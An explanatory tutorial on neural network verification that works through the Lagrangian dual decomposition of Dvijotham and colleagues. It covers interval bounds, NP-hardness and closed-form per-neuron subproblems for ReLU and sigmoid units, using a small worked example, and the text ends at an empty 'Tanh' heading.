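# Splitting neural network verification into separate problems for each layer and neuron

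## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why is it hard?

Verifying a neural network means proving that it satisfies a stated rule for every input in a given set. The rule might be that an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel changes a little, or that a collision-avoidance network always gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is far away. Testing can only check a sample of these inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) points out that the set of possible inputs is in effect infinite, so a network can pass every test and still break the rule on an untested input. A verifier instead uses a mathematical argument that covers all the inputs together.

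One such argument, from optimisation, appears in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018). The paper attaches a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on any violation, to every equation that links one layer of a network to the next. The search for the worst input then splits into many small problems. The method starts from a particular way of writing down the network and the rule, and this formulation already shows most of why verification is hard.

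### The network as a list of equations

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, and each layer does two things to the numbers that arrive from the layer before. It first forms weighted sums. If x is the incoming vector, W a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants (the biases), the sums are z = Wx + b. The entries of z are the pre-activations, one per neuron. Each neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function h to its pre-activation and passes on the result, x = h(z), which is its activation. Training chooses the weights and biases; verification takes them as they are. With x⁰ for the input and L layers in all, the network amounts to the equations

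zˡ = Wˡxˡ + bˡ and xˡ⁺¹ = hˡ(zˡ), for l = 0, 1, …, L − 1,

and its output is xᴸ. These equations are the linking constraints, because they tie the variables of each layer to those of the next.

Without h, the network would be a single linear map and would be easy to verify. The most common choice of h is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is called active if its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise. Two other choices are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. All three functions act on each neuron separately and never decrease as z grows.

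Max-pooling, which is common in image networks, takes a group of numbers and passes on the largest. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives a network of three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers u and v as ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v). The last two terms only carry v through the layer. A ReLU network can therefore express max-pooling, though it needs extra neurons and layers to do so.

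### Verification as a maximisation

Suppose the rule is a linear inequality on the output, cᵀxᴸ + d ≤ 0, and S is the set of allowed inputs. The verification problem is then to

maximise cᵀxᴸ + d, subject to the linking constraints and x⁰ ∈ S.

The quantity to maximise measures how badly an input violates the rule. A maximum of zero or less proves that no input in S breaks the rule. If the maximum is positive, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A rule made up of several inequalities needs one maximisation for each.

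Robustness to small input changes is the main case. For an image that the network labels correctly, S contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the original. The network computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. To rule out a switch from the true label i to a rival label j, we set cⱼ = 1, cᵢ = −1, every other entry of c to 0, and d = 0, so that the objective is the rival's score minus the true label's score. With ten labels, nine such maximisations determine whether the network is robust for that image and that ε. The result does not apply to other images.

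Other rules fit the same form, some after a little work. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and issue an advisory, either "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues proved that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, which again means one inequality for each of the other advisories. They also proved that it is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. This rule requires only that some other advisory scores better, so it is no longer a list of inequalities that must all hold. An extra layer that computes the best of the other scores reduces the rule to a single inequality. Bollig also lists rules that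 compare two runs. A fairness rule, for instance, requires the same loan decision for two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity, and an equivalence rule requires a small network to agree with the large one it is meant to replace. To check such rules, a verifier has to place two copies of a network, or two different networks, side by side and treat them as one.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

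Let the inputs be two numbers a and b, each between −1 and 1, and let there be two ReLU neurons with pre-activations

z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b.

The output is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), so in the notation above L = 1 and c = (1, 1).

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which makes four cases. If both are active, the output is z₁ + z₂ = 2a, which is at most 2. If only the first is active, the output is a + b, and if only the second is active, it is a − b. Both of these are also at most 2. If neither is active, the output is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the network reaches it when a = 1, for any value of b.

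The rules that the output is at most 3.5 and that it is at most 2.5 are both true. Writing them as violations, with d = −3.5 and d = −2.5, gives maxima of −1.5 and −0.5, so the second rule leaves a verifier much less room for error.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

Checking every case worked because there were only four. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. Each aircraft network that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases never occur, and a good solver can rule out others early, but the number still grows too fast to check them one by one.

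A solver also can't rely on climbing towards the maximum, because the problem is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The graph of the ReLU is not convex, because it contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, ½), since ReLU(0) = 0. In a convex problem, a search that can no longer improve has found the best value. In the small network, however, a search that starts at a = −0.5, b = 0 stops at an output of 0, although the maximum is 2, because both ReLUs are inactive and the output is 0 at every nearby point.

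Finding the exact maximum is also unlikely to have a fast general algorithm, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge family of problems for which nobody has ever found one. Katz and colleagues argued this for ReLU networks by a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". Sälzer and Lange (2022) found in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the result was right but the proof was faulty. The network accepts any real number between 0 and 1, while 3SAT allows only two truth values, and the part of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 did not exclude any values.

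Their repaired construction is short enough to follow. Give the network one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each of the n variables, a single hidden layer of ReLUs, and the output

Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ (penalty for each clause),

where two ReLUs supply each absolute value, as ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½). The sum of absolute values is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The penalty for the clause above is ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂). At truth values it is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if the clause is true. So the output reaches n/2 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and stays below n/2 otherwise. Anyone who could compute the maximum of this network could solve 3SAT.

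The construction needs only one hidden layer, one output and a box of inputs, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange trace the hardness to the ReLUs. Fixing which ReLUs are active leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, so networks with a bounded number of ReLUs are easy to verify, however many inputs they have. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so every violation has a short certificate that is quick to check. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, as Bollig notes for rules that quantify over all inputs, and nobody expects such problems to have short certificates in general.

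Verification is also NP-hard for networks with smooth units. Dvijotham and colleagues show this for one hidden layer of sigmoids, where the problem includes maximising a weighted sum of sigmoids, which was already known to be NP-hard. With several layers, it is not known whether an exact algorithm exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that exact verification of networks with sigmoid and tanh units is decidable if and only if the theory of real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, which is an open problem in logic. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions on the weights, and at any depth if one may relax every constraint by some small amount δ. That relaxation changes the question, though it is probably harmless in practice.

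These hardness results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. But approximation is hard too. According to *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the largest ε that an exact verifier would certify, unless P = NP. A fast method may still give good bounds on the networks people care about, but there is no guarantee in advance of how good they will be.

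### Bounds from below and from above

An attack is a search for an input that breaks the rule, usually by following the slope of the objective from some starting point. The violation at any input it finds cannot exceed the maximum, so an attack gives a lower bound on the maximum. If the value is positive, the attack has refuted the rule. If not, the rule may be true, or the attack may be weak. Dvijotham and colleagues cite work in which stronger attacks broke networks that had looked robust. On the small network, an attack that evaluates a = 1, b = 0 finds the value 2. This is the true maximum, but the attack doesn't show that another input, such as a = 0.9, b = −0.3, isn't worse.

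A proof needs an upper bound, a number that the violation cannot exceed for any input in S. If that number is at most zero, the rule holds. If it is positive and the best attack value is at most zero, the rule is neither proved nor disproved. Attacks give lower bounds on the maximum violation and verifiers give upper bounds, so the gap between the two measures the remaining uncertainty about the maximum.

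A sound verifier never certifies a false rule. A complete verifier also settles every question, given enough time. Liu and colleagues require that a complete verifier never answer "unknown" and that it report a violation only where there is one. A method that computes a valid upper bound and stops is sound but, in general, incomplete, since the rule may be true and the bound too loose to prove it. Dvijotham and colleagues describe their own method this way. A verifier must be sound, but it can give up completeness to run faster. Branch and bound can restore completeness by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one. Both definitions assume exact arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues leave the rounding errors of real computers out of their survey.

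### Interval arithmetic

The simplest upper bound comes from pushing intervals through the network one layer at a time. Suppose each entry of x lies between a lower limit x̲ and an upper limit x̄. A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight at its upper limit. Write [W]₊ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to 0, and [W]₋ for W with its positive entries set to 0. Then

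z̲ = [W]₊x̲ + [W]₋x̄ + b,

z̄ = [W]₊x̄ + [W]₋x̲ + b.

(The last limit in the 2018 paper's formula for z̄ is misprinted as the lower limit on z and should be the lower limit on x.) Because ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, the layer's activations lie between h(z̲) and h(z̄). These values become the limits on the next layer's input, and the same step is repeated for each layer up to the output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

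In the small network, a and b lie in [−1, 1], so the intervals for z₁ and z₂ are both [−2, 2]. Both activations then lie in [0, 2], and the output is at most 4. This bound is sound but twice the true maximum. It proves neither rule, because the bound on the violation is 0.5 for the limit of 3.5 and 1.5 for the limit of 2.5.

The loss arises because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if each had its own copy of a and b. Each interval is exact on its own. The pre-activation z₁ reaches 2 at a = b = 1, and z₂ reaches 2 at a = 1 and b = −1. But no single input achieves both, since z₁ + z₂ = 2a is never more than 2. In a deeper network the same thing happens at every layer, and each layer starts from limits that are already too wide.

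The intervals are still necessary. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues takes as input lower and upper limits on every pre-activation and activation, called the intermediate bounds, and they stress that the quality of the final bound depends crucially on these limits. Interval arithmetic gets them with the least computation. To prove a bound below 4 on the small network, a verifier has to account for at least part of the dependence between z₁ and z₂ through a and b. A bound of 3.5 would be enough for the first rule, while the second needs 2.5.

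## How do multipliers split the problem into one piece per layer?

Interval arithmetic gives 4 on the small network because it allows the two neurons to have different inputs. Enforcing every linking constraint would rule this out, but that means solving the original NP-hard problem. Lagrangian relaxation, a standard optimisation technique, is a compromise. It allows the variables to violate the constraints, but changes the objective in proportion to each violation, at a rate called a multiplier. Dvijotham and colleagues treat every linking constraint of the network this way. The multipliers are then the only connection between one layer and the next, so the maximisation separates into small independent problems.

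### A price on every equation

The objective cᵀxᴸ + d refers to the output xᴸ, which equals hᴸ⁻¹(zᴸ⁻¹). Substituting this removes xᴸ and leaves an objective in the last pre-activations, cᵀhᴸ⁻¹(zᴸ⁻¹) + d. Each equation zˡ = Wˡxˡ + bˡ now receives a vector of multipliers μˡ, with one entry per neuron, and each remaining equation xˡ⁺¹ = hˡ(zˡ) receives a vector λˡ. Adding the multiplied differences to the objective gives the Lagrangian:

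cᵀhᴸ⁻¹(zᴸ⁻¹) + d

+ Σ (μˡ)ᵀ(zˡ − Wˡxˡ − bˡ), summed over l = 0, …, L − 1,

+ Σ (λˡ)ᵀ(xˡ⁺¹ − hˡ(zˡ)), summed over l = 0, …, L − 2.

The second sum stops one layer earlier because the substitution has already used the last activation equation.

The verifier holds the multipliers fixed, drops the linking constraints and maximises the Lagrangian over all the x and z, treating them as unrelated variables. x⁰ must still lie in S, and every pre-activation and hidden activation must still lie within its intermediate bounds. The resulting maximum, g(μ, λ), is the dual bound.

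A multiplier sets how much the Lagrangian changes per unit of error in the equation z = Wx + b. If μ is −½ for some neuron, the Lagrangian falls by ½ when the maximisation picks a z that is 1 above Wx + b, and rises by ½ when z is 1 below. A multiplier that discourages an error in one direction therefore rewards the opposite error, so no fixed multiplier can be relied on to make the equation hold. Multipliers may have either sign because each sign discourages error in only one direction, and the equation can fail in either.

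Liu and colleagues interpret the multipliers as shadow prices, a concept from control theory. They treat the layers as successive time steps of a dynamic system, and a shadow price measures how much the final objective would change per unit change in a pre-activation. Without the limits on the activations, the multipliers in their derivation equal, up to sign, the weights that a backward pass through the network computes. With the limits included, this equality no longer holds, and the multipliers can be chosen freely.

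### Every choice gives an upper bound

Take any input in S and run it through the network. The intermediate bounds hold for every input in S, so the pre-activations and activations of this run lie within them, and the run is one of the candidates in the relaxed maximisation. The run also satisfies every linking constraint. Each bracket in the Lagrangian is then 0, and the Lagrangian equals cᵀxᴸ + d whatever the multipliers are. Since g(μ, λ) is the largest value over all candidates, it is at least as large as the violation at this input. The input was arbitrary, so

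g(μ, λ) ≥ the worst violation, for every μ and every λ.

This property is called weak duality. The proof works for h of any shape, and S doesn't have to be convex, but the intermediate bounds must be correct. If one of them is too narrow, the candidates may exclude a real run and g may come out too small, so an error in the interval computation would make the verifier unsound.

The intermediate bounds are redundant in the original problem, because the linking constraints and S already imply them. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* that adding these bounds leaves the original solution unchanged but tightens the relaxation. Without them, the relaxation would give no bound on the small network. Each neuron's problem would be to maximise μz + ReLU(z) over all real z. This expression is bounded above as z grows only if μ is at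 most −1, and as z falls only if μ is at least 0, so no value of μ gives a finite maximum.

### Collecting the terms

The split comes from multiplying out the Lagrangian and noting where each variable occurs. For a hidden layer, with l between 1 and L − 1, the activations xˡ occur in two equations. The one that produces them, xˡ = hˡ⁻¹(zˡ⁻¹), contributes (λˡ⁻¹)ᵀxˡ. The one that uses them, zˡ = Wˡxˡ + bˡ, contributes −(μˡ)ᵀWˡxˡ. Together these make

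(λˡ⁻¹ − (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ)ᵀxˡ.

The two multipliers have different layer indices because one comes from the equation that produces xˡ and the other from the equation that uses xˡ. No equation produces the input x⁰, so its only term is −(μ⁰)ᵀW⁰x⁰.

The pre-activations zˡ also occur twice, as (μˡ)ᵀzˡ and as −(λˡ)ᵀhˡ(zˡ). In the last layer there is no λ, but the objective supplies the term cᵀhᴸ⁻¹(zᴸ⁻¹), which has the same form if we define λᴸ⁻¹ = −c. The rule itself thus determines the last λ, and only the others are free. The biases leave a constant −(μˡ)ᵀbˡ for each layer. In full,

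g(μ, λ) = d − Σ (μˡ)ᵀbˡ

+ the maximum over x⁰ in S of −(μ⁰)ᵀW⁰x⁰

+ Σ, for l = 1, …, L − 1, of the maximum over xˡ of (λˡ⁻¹ − (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ)ᵀxˡ

+ Σ, for l = 0, …, L − 1, of the maximum over zˡ of (μˡ)ᵀzˡ − (λˡ)ᵀhˡ(zˡ).

These maximisations share no variables, and no constraint links them. The maximum of the sum is therefore the sum of the maxima, so a computer can solve the problems separately and in parallel.

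For one of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, the split replaces the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases with 300 problems in one variable each, plus a choice of about 600 multipliers, two for each ReLU. The split loses exactness, because g is an upper bound on the worst violation and may be well above it.

### The activations of a hidden layer

Write r = λˡ⁻¹ − (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ for the coefficients of xˡ. The problem is to maximise rᵀxˡ when each entry of xˡ has its own lower and upper limit. An entry with a positive coefficient goes to its upper limit and one with a negative coefficient goes to its lower limit. If the coefficient is 0, the entry makes no difference. The maximum is

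[r]₊ᵀx̄ˡ + [r]₋ᵀx̲ˡ,

with the same bracket notation as in interval arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues write the same quantity with the midpoint m and half-width w of each interval, as rᵀm + |r|ᵀw. The first term is the value at the middle of the box, and the second is what the freedom to move away from the middle adds. That second term disappears when r = 0, which happens when λˡ⁻¹ equals (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ. (Midpoints and half-widths also speed up interval arithmetic. A linear layer sends m to Wm + b and w to |W|w, which takes two matrix products where the formula with lower and upper limits takes four.)

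*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same Lagrangian but limits only the input and the pre-activations, not the hidden activations. Each hidden activation can then take any real value, so the maximum of rᵀxˡ is infinite unless r is 0. A finite bound therefore requires λˡ⁻¹ = (Wˡ)ᵀμˡ, which means that μ determines λ. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) restates the 2018 method with its original limits on both the hidden activations and the pre-activations. Every choice of multipliers then gives a finite bound, so a search for good multipliers can move in any direction without checking a side condition.

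### The pre-activations

The function hˡ acts on each neuron separately, so the problem for zˡ separates further, into one problem per neuron:

maximise μz − λh(z) over z between z̲ and z̄.

Here μ and λ are the two multipliers for this neuron. However wide or deep the network is, the problem is to find the maximum of a known function of one variable over an interval, and for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh a formula gives the exact solution. Max-pooling is an exception because each unit takes several pre-activations as input, so they must be handled together in one slightly larger problem.

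Many networks end in a linear layer with no activation function. The same formulas cover this case if h is the identity in the last layer. The problem for an output neuron is then to maximise (μ + c)z, and the solution is again one of the two limits.

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues later simplified the notation. They treat the linear step and the activation step as two separate layers, each with a single vector of multipliers. The method then requires only an efficient way to maximise μᵀx − λᵀh(x) over a box for every layer function h. If h(x) = Wx + b, this expression is (μ − Wᵀλ)ᵀx − λᵀb, which is the earlier problem for hidden activations in different notation. This form makes it easier to see that the method covers convolutions and average pooling, which are linear steps with a particular W. Batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values) is also a linear step once training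 has fixed its parameters. Skip connections, which carry a layer's values past the next few layers unchanged, also fit with a suitable choice of weight matrices and activation functions.

### The input

The remaining problem is to maximise vᵀx over the allowed inputs S, with v = −(W⁰)ᵀμ⁰. The method requires only that S is bounded and that linear functions can be maximised over it quickly.

For a box, each input is set to its upper or lower limit according to the sign of its coefficient, as with hidden activations. This also covers the common case in which pixels may change by up to ε but must stay between black and white, because the allowed inputs still form a box.

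A norm ball contains every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, where x̂ is the original input and ‖·‖ is some way of measuring the size of a change. Any such x has the form x̂ + εu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, so vᵀx = vᵀx̂ + εvᵀu. The largest value of vᵀu over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 is by definition the dual norm of v, written ‖v‖∗. The maximum is therefore

−(μ⁰)ᵀW⁰x̂ + ε‖(W⁰)ᵀμ⁰‖∗.

If the norm is the largest absolute change to any single input, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the formula matches the one for a box. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute value of any entry.

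In their appendix, Dvijotham and colleagues give the result for norm balls as bᵀμ − ‖Wᵀμ‖∗. This formula omits the ball's centre and radius, and its minus sign is correct for a minimum rather than a maximum. These are probably slips in the write-up, but anyone implementing the method from the paper should correct them, because the printed formula can give a number below the true maximum, as in the small network below.

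The third kind of set lets at most k inputs change, each by at most ε. Changing input i by ε in the direction that increases the objective adds ε|vᵢ|, and the changes don't affect each other. The maximum therefore comes from changing the k inputs with the largest |vᵢ|, and it equals vᵀx̂ plus ε times the sum of those k values. Dvijotham and colleagues state the rule for a limit on the number of non-zero inputs, which becomes a limit on the number of changes when each input is measured from x̂.

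This set is not convex. With two inputs and k = 1, it is a cross, and the segment between the tips of two neighbouring arms lies outside it. The input problem is still easy because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Discrete sets can be easy for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, each input is 0 or 1 and marks whether an edge of a graph belongs to a spanning tree. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects every node without a loop. A standard algorithm for maximum spanning trees solves this input problem exactly.

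### The small network with prices

The small network, with z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b, has one layer, so λ = −c = (−1, −1), and μ₁ and μ₂ are the only free multipliers. With the limits from interval arithmetic, each neuron has to maximise

μz + ReLU(z) over −2 ≤ z ≤ 2,

and the input has to maximise −μ₁(a + b) − μ₂(a − b).

With μ = (0, 0), each neuron's problem is to maximise ReLU(z) independently of the other neuron, and the maximum is 2, at z = 2. The input problem contributes 0, so the total is 4, the same as the interval bound. The two bounds match in a network of any depth when every free multiplier is 0, because g then reduces to the maximum of cᵀh(z) + d over the limits on the last pre-activations, which is the interval bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues note the same equivalence in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (2019). The best multipliers therefore never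 give a looser bound than interval arithmetic.

Now take μ = (−½, −½). Each neuron maximises −z/2 + ReLU(z). At z = 2 this is −1 + 2 = 1, at z = 0 it is 0, and at z = −2 it is 1. The function is straight between these points, so its maximum is 1. The input problem maximises ½(a + b) + ½(a − b), which is simply a, and its maximum is also 1. The total is

1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

The neurons may still use different inputs, but this now loosens the bound less. Each neuron's value is 1 lower than in the first calculation, and the input problem adds back only 1 in total, because the two terms in b cancel. They cancel because b raises one pre-activation by exactly as much as it lowers the other, a fact that interval arithmetic does not use.

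With a bound of 3, the verifier proves that the output is at most 3.5, since the violation is at most −0.5. It cannot prove that the output is at most 2.5, although this is true, because no choice of μ gives a bound below 3. With the misprinted formula for norm balls, the input problem would contribute −1 instead of 1, and the total would be 1, which is below the true maximum of 2.

Other multipliers give other valid bounds, some of them poor:

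| μ₁ = μ₂ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Input | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| −¼ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| −½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A multiplier of −1 is too large in magnitude. Each neuron's subproblem now has its optimum at z = −2, where undershooting improves its objective by 2, and the resulting bound is worse than the interval bound. It is still correct, by weak duality.

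The small network has only one layer, so it has no problem for hidden activations. Writing the final sum as a separate linear layer, y = x₁ + x₂, creates one. The activations x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 2]. If the multiplier on the new equation is −1, the problem for y contributes nothing and the coefficients of the activations are r = (λ₁ + 1, λ₂ + 1). With λ = (−1, −1), r is 0 and everything is as before. With λ = (−½, −½), both coefficients are ½, both activations take their upper limit of 2, and the activation problem contributes 2. Each neuron now maximises μz + ½ReLU(z), and the best choice is μ = (−¼, −¼). The neurons contribute ½ each and the input ½, which brings the total to 3.5. This is half a unit higher than before because the two multipliers on each activation no longer match.

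Limiting the number of changed inputs also tightens the bound in this example. If only one of a and b may differ from 0, then a + b and a − b both lie in [−1, 1]. With μ = (−½, −½), each neuron contributes ½ and the input contributes 1, so the bound is 2. This is exact, because a = 1, b = 0 reaches it. The improvement comes entirely from the narrower limits on the pre-activations. A verifier that computed those limits from the whole box would still get 3.

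### Convexity and stopping early

The totals in the table fall in a straight line from 4 to 3 and then rise in a straight line to 6. For μ = (−t, −t), the bound is 4 − 2t when t is between 0 and ½, and 6t when t is between ½ and 1. This V-shaped function is convex, as is the dual bound for every network.

To see why, fix x and z. The Lagrangian is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the multipliers, so it is an affine function of them. For each choice of multipliers, the bound g is the maximum of these affine functions over all candidate x and z. Now take two choices of multipliers and the point halfway between them. At the halfway point, each affine function equals the average of its values at the two ends, and neither of those values exceeds g there. So g at the halfway point is at most the average of g at the two ends. The same argument, with a weighted average, works for any other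 point between them. Like weak duality, this holds however h curves and even if S has gaps.

The verifier now solves a convex minimisation over multipliers instead of a non-convex maximisation over inputs. Unlike a search over inputs, a search over multipliers cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, because every local minimum of g is also a global minimum. The difficulty of the original problem remains as a gap between the lowest value of g and the true worst violation. In the small network, this gap is 3 − 2 = 1.

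Every multiplier gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and keep the lowest bound found so far. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore call their method "anytime". *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) shows that a related way of splitting the network has the same property.

Stopping early is often sensible because the verifier needs only g ≤ 0, not the minimum of g. For the rule that the output is at most 3.5, the multipliers (−¼, −¼) suffice because they bound the violation by exactly 0. They also serve as a certificate, since anyone who has the network, the intermediate bounds and the multipliers can recompute g with one pass through the layers, without trusting the program that found them. Gowal and colleagues train a second neural network to predict the multipliers, since a bad prediction loosens the bound but cannot make it false. True rules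 about ReLU networks are not expected to have short certificates in general, so there must be some for which no multipliers bring g down to 0. The 2.5 rule on the small network is one example.

A positive bound therefore doesn't show whether the property holds, even at the best multipliers, so the result should be "unknown". Liu and colleagues are careless on this point. They write that the property fails if the minimum of g is not negative, and their sample code reports a violation whenever the minimum is positive. The minimum for the 2.5 rule is 0.5, so their code would report a violation even though the rule is true.

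The verifier can also use this method to tighten the intermediate bounds. For the upper limit on one activation, it cuts the network off at that layer, takes the activation as the objective and computes a dual bound; for the lower limit, it uses minus the activation. Dvijotham and colleagues stress that a search stopped early still gives a valid limit here too. Putting the tighter limits back into the Lagrangian removes candidates from the maximisation, so g can only fall or stay the same for any given multipliers. However, this adds two problems for every hidden neuron, and De Palma and colleagues warn that the step can easily become the bottleneck. They describe the usual practice as using a method that needs little compute for the intermediate bounds and one that needs more for the output alone.

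## How is the problem for a single ReLU, sigmoid or tanh unit solved?

The split leaves one small problem per neuron, which is to find the maximum of a curve between the neuron's lower and upper limits. A program that underestimates this maximum for even one neuron can certify a false rule.

With one neuron at a time, the layer indices can go. Write l and u for the two limits and

q(z) = μz − λh(z)

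for the curve. Over a closed interval, a continuous curve has its highest point at an end, at a kink or at a point where its slope is 0. For ReLU, sigmoid and tanh there are only a few such points, so a program can evaluate q at each of them and keep the largest value. Dvijotham and colleagues take this approach in the appendix to their 2018 paper, though two of their printed formulas contain errors.

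### ReLU

If h is the ReLU, q equals μz to the left of 0 and (μ − λ)z to the right. Each piece is straight, so its highest point is one of its ends. When l < 0 < u, this leaves three points to compare:

maximum of q = max(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u).

The 0 in the middle is the value at the kink. It is the maximum only if q does not rise on either side of the kink, which requires 0 ≤ μ ≤ λ. For example, with μ = 0.3 and λ = 1 on [−2, 2], q is −0.6 and −1.4 at the ends, so the maximum is 0. Checking only the ends would give −0.6, which is too low. If λ is negative, the slope of q increases at the kink, so q is convex and its maximum is always at one of the ends. In the small network, λ is −1 for both neurons, so the kink never determined an entry in its table.

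Some intervals lie entirely on one side of 0. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and the ReLU passes z through unchanged, so q(z) = (μ − λ)z, and the maximum is at u if μ ≥ λ and at l otherwise. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and its output is 0, so q(z) = μz, and the maximum is at u if μ ≥ 0 and at l otherwise. De Palma and colleagues call the first kind of unit passing, the second blocking, and all others ambiguous.

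Units that are always on or always off need not loosen the bound, because q is zero everywhere when μ = λ for an always-on unit or μ = 0 for an always-off unit. For an ambiguous unit with negative λ, the maximum of q is above 0 for every μ. It is smallest when q has the same value at l and u, which happens at μ = λu/(u − l). The maximum is then λul/(u − l), which is positive because λ and l are both negative. With λ = −1 on [−2, 2], this gives μ = −½ and a maximum of 1, the values used for the best bound in the table.

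The same comparison works for any function made of straight pieces. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, also has its only kink at 0. Hard tanh, which clips z to the range from −1 to 1, has kinks at −1 and 1, so there are up to four points to compare.

### Sigmoid

The sigmoid has no kinks, so the only candidates besides the ends are stationary points, where the slope of q is 0. Differentiating σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) gives e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)², which is the same as σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope of q is therefore 0 when

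μ − λσ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 0.

Dividing by λ turns this into a quadratic equation in σ(z), with the solutions

σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2.

The product σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is always positive and has a maximum of ¼ at z = 0, so stationary points exist only if 0 < μ/λ ≤ ¼. For any other ratio, or if λ = 0, q has no interior maximum, and comparing its values at the two ends is enough.

The quadratic gives the value of the sigmoid, not the pre-activation z. To recover z, we need the inverse of the sigmoid, which is the logit, log(s/(1 − s)). The two solutions for σ(z) add up to 1, so their logits differ only in sign. The stationary points are −p and p, where

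p = log[(1 + √(1 − 4μ/λ)) / (1 − √(1 − 4μ/λ))].

One of them is a local maximum of q and the other a local minimum, except when μ/λ = ¼, where they merge at 0 and are neither. As De Palma and colleagues note, the second derivative of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which is positive for negative z and negative for positive z. The second derivative of q is −λ times this. If λ is positive, q is therefore concave to the left of 0, and its local maximum is at −p. If λ is negative, q is concave to the right of 0, and its local maximum is at p.

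A local maximum may still be lower than one of the ends. When μ and λ are both positive, q rises until −p, falls until p and then rises again, so the only other possible maximum is at u. When both are negative, q falls, rises and falls again, and the alternative is l. If the stationary point lies outside the interval, a program can replace it with the nearest end. Two evaluations are then always enough:

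| Signs, with 0 < μ/λ ≤ ¼ | Stationary point | End to compare |
|---|---|---|
| μ and λ positive | −p | u |
| μ and λ negative | p | l |

With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1 on the interval [−4, 4], the ratio μ/λ is 0.1 and √0.6 is about 0.775, so the sigmoid equals 0.113 or 0.887 at the stationary points, which are at about −2.063 and 2.063. At −2.063, q is −0.206 − 0.113 = −0.319. At the upper end it is 0.4 − 0.982 = −0.582, so the maximum is −0.319. If the upper end u were past about 6.8, the maximum would be there instead, because the term 0.1z would raise q(u) above −0.319.

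De Palma and colleagues need the same roots for a related way of splitting the network, and their formula includes the logit. In the notation here, they require μ/λ to be at most ¼ but omit the requirement that it be positive. If the ratio is negative, the roots are below 0 or above 1, where the logit is undefined.

The formula also applies to the small network if sigmoids replace its two ReLUs. The output is then σ(a + b) + σ(a − b), with a and b still between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 2σ(1), about 1.4621, at a = 1 and b = 0, while interval arithmetic gives 2σ(2), about 1.7616. As before, λ is −1 for both neurons. Setting μ to −0.1966 for both, which is minus the slope of the sigmoid at z = 1, puts the stationary point p at 1. Each neuron then contributes −0.1966 + 0.7311 = 0.5344, slightly more than the 0.5124 at the lower end. The input contributes 2 × 0.1966 = 0.3932. The total is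 1.4621, so the dual bound equals the true maximum, whereas for ReLUs the bound could not go below 3 and the true maximum was 2.

### Tanh

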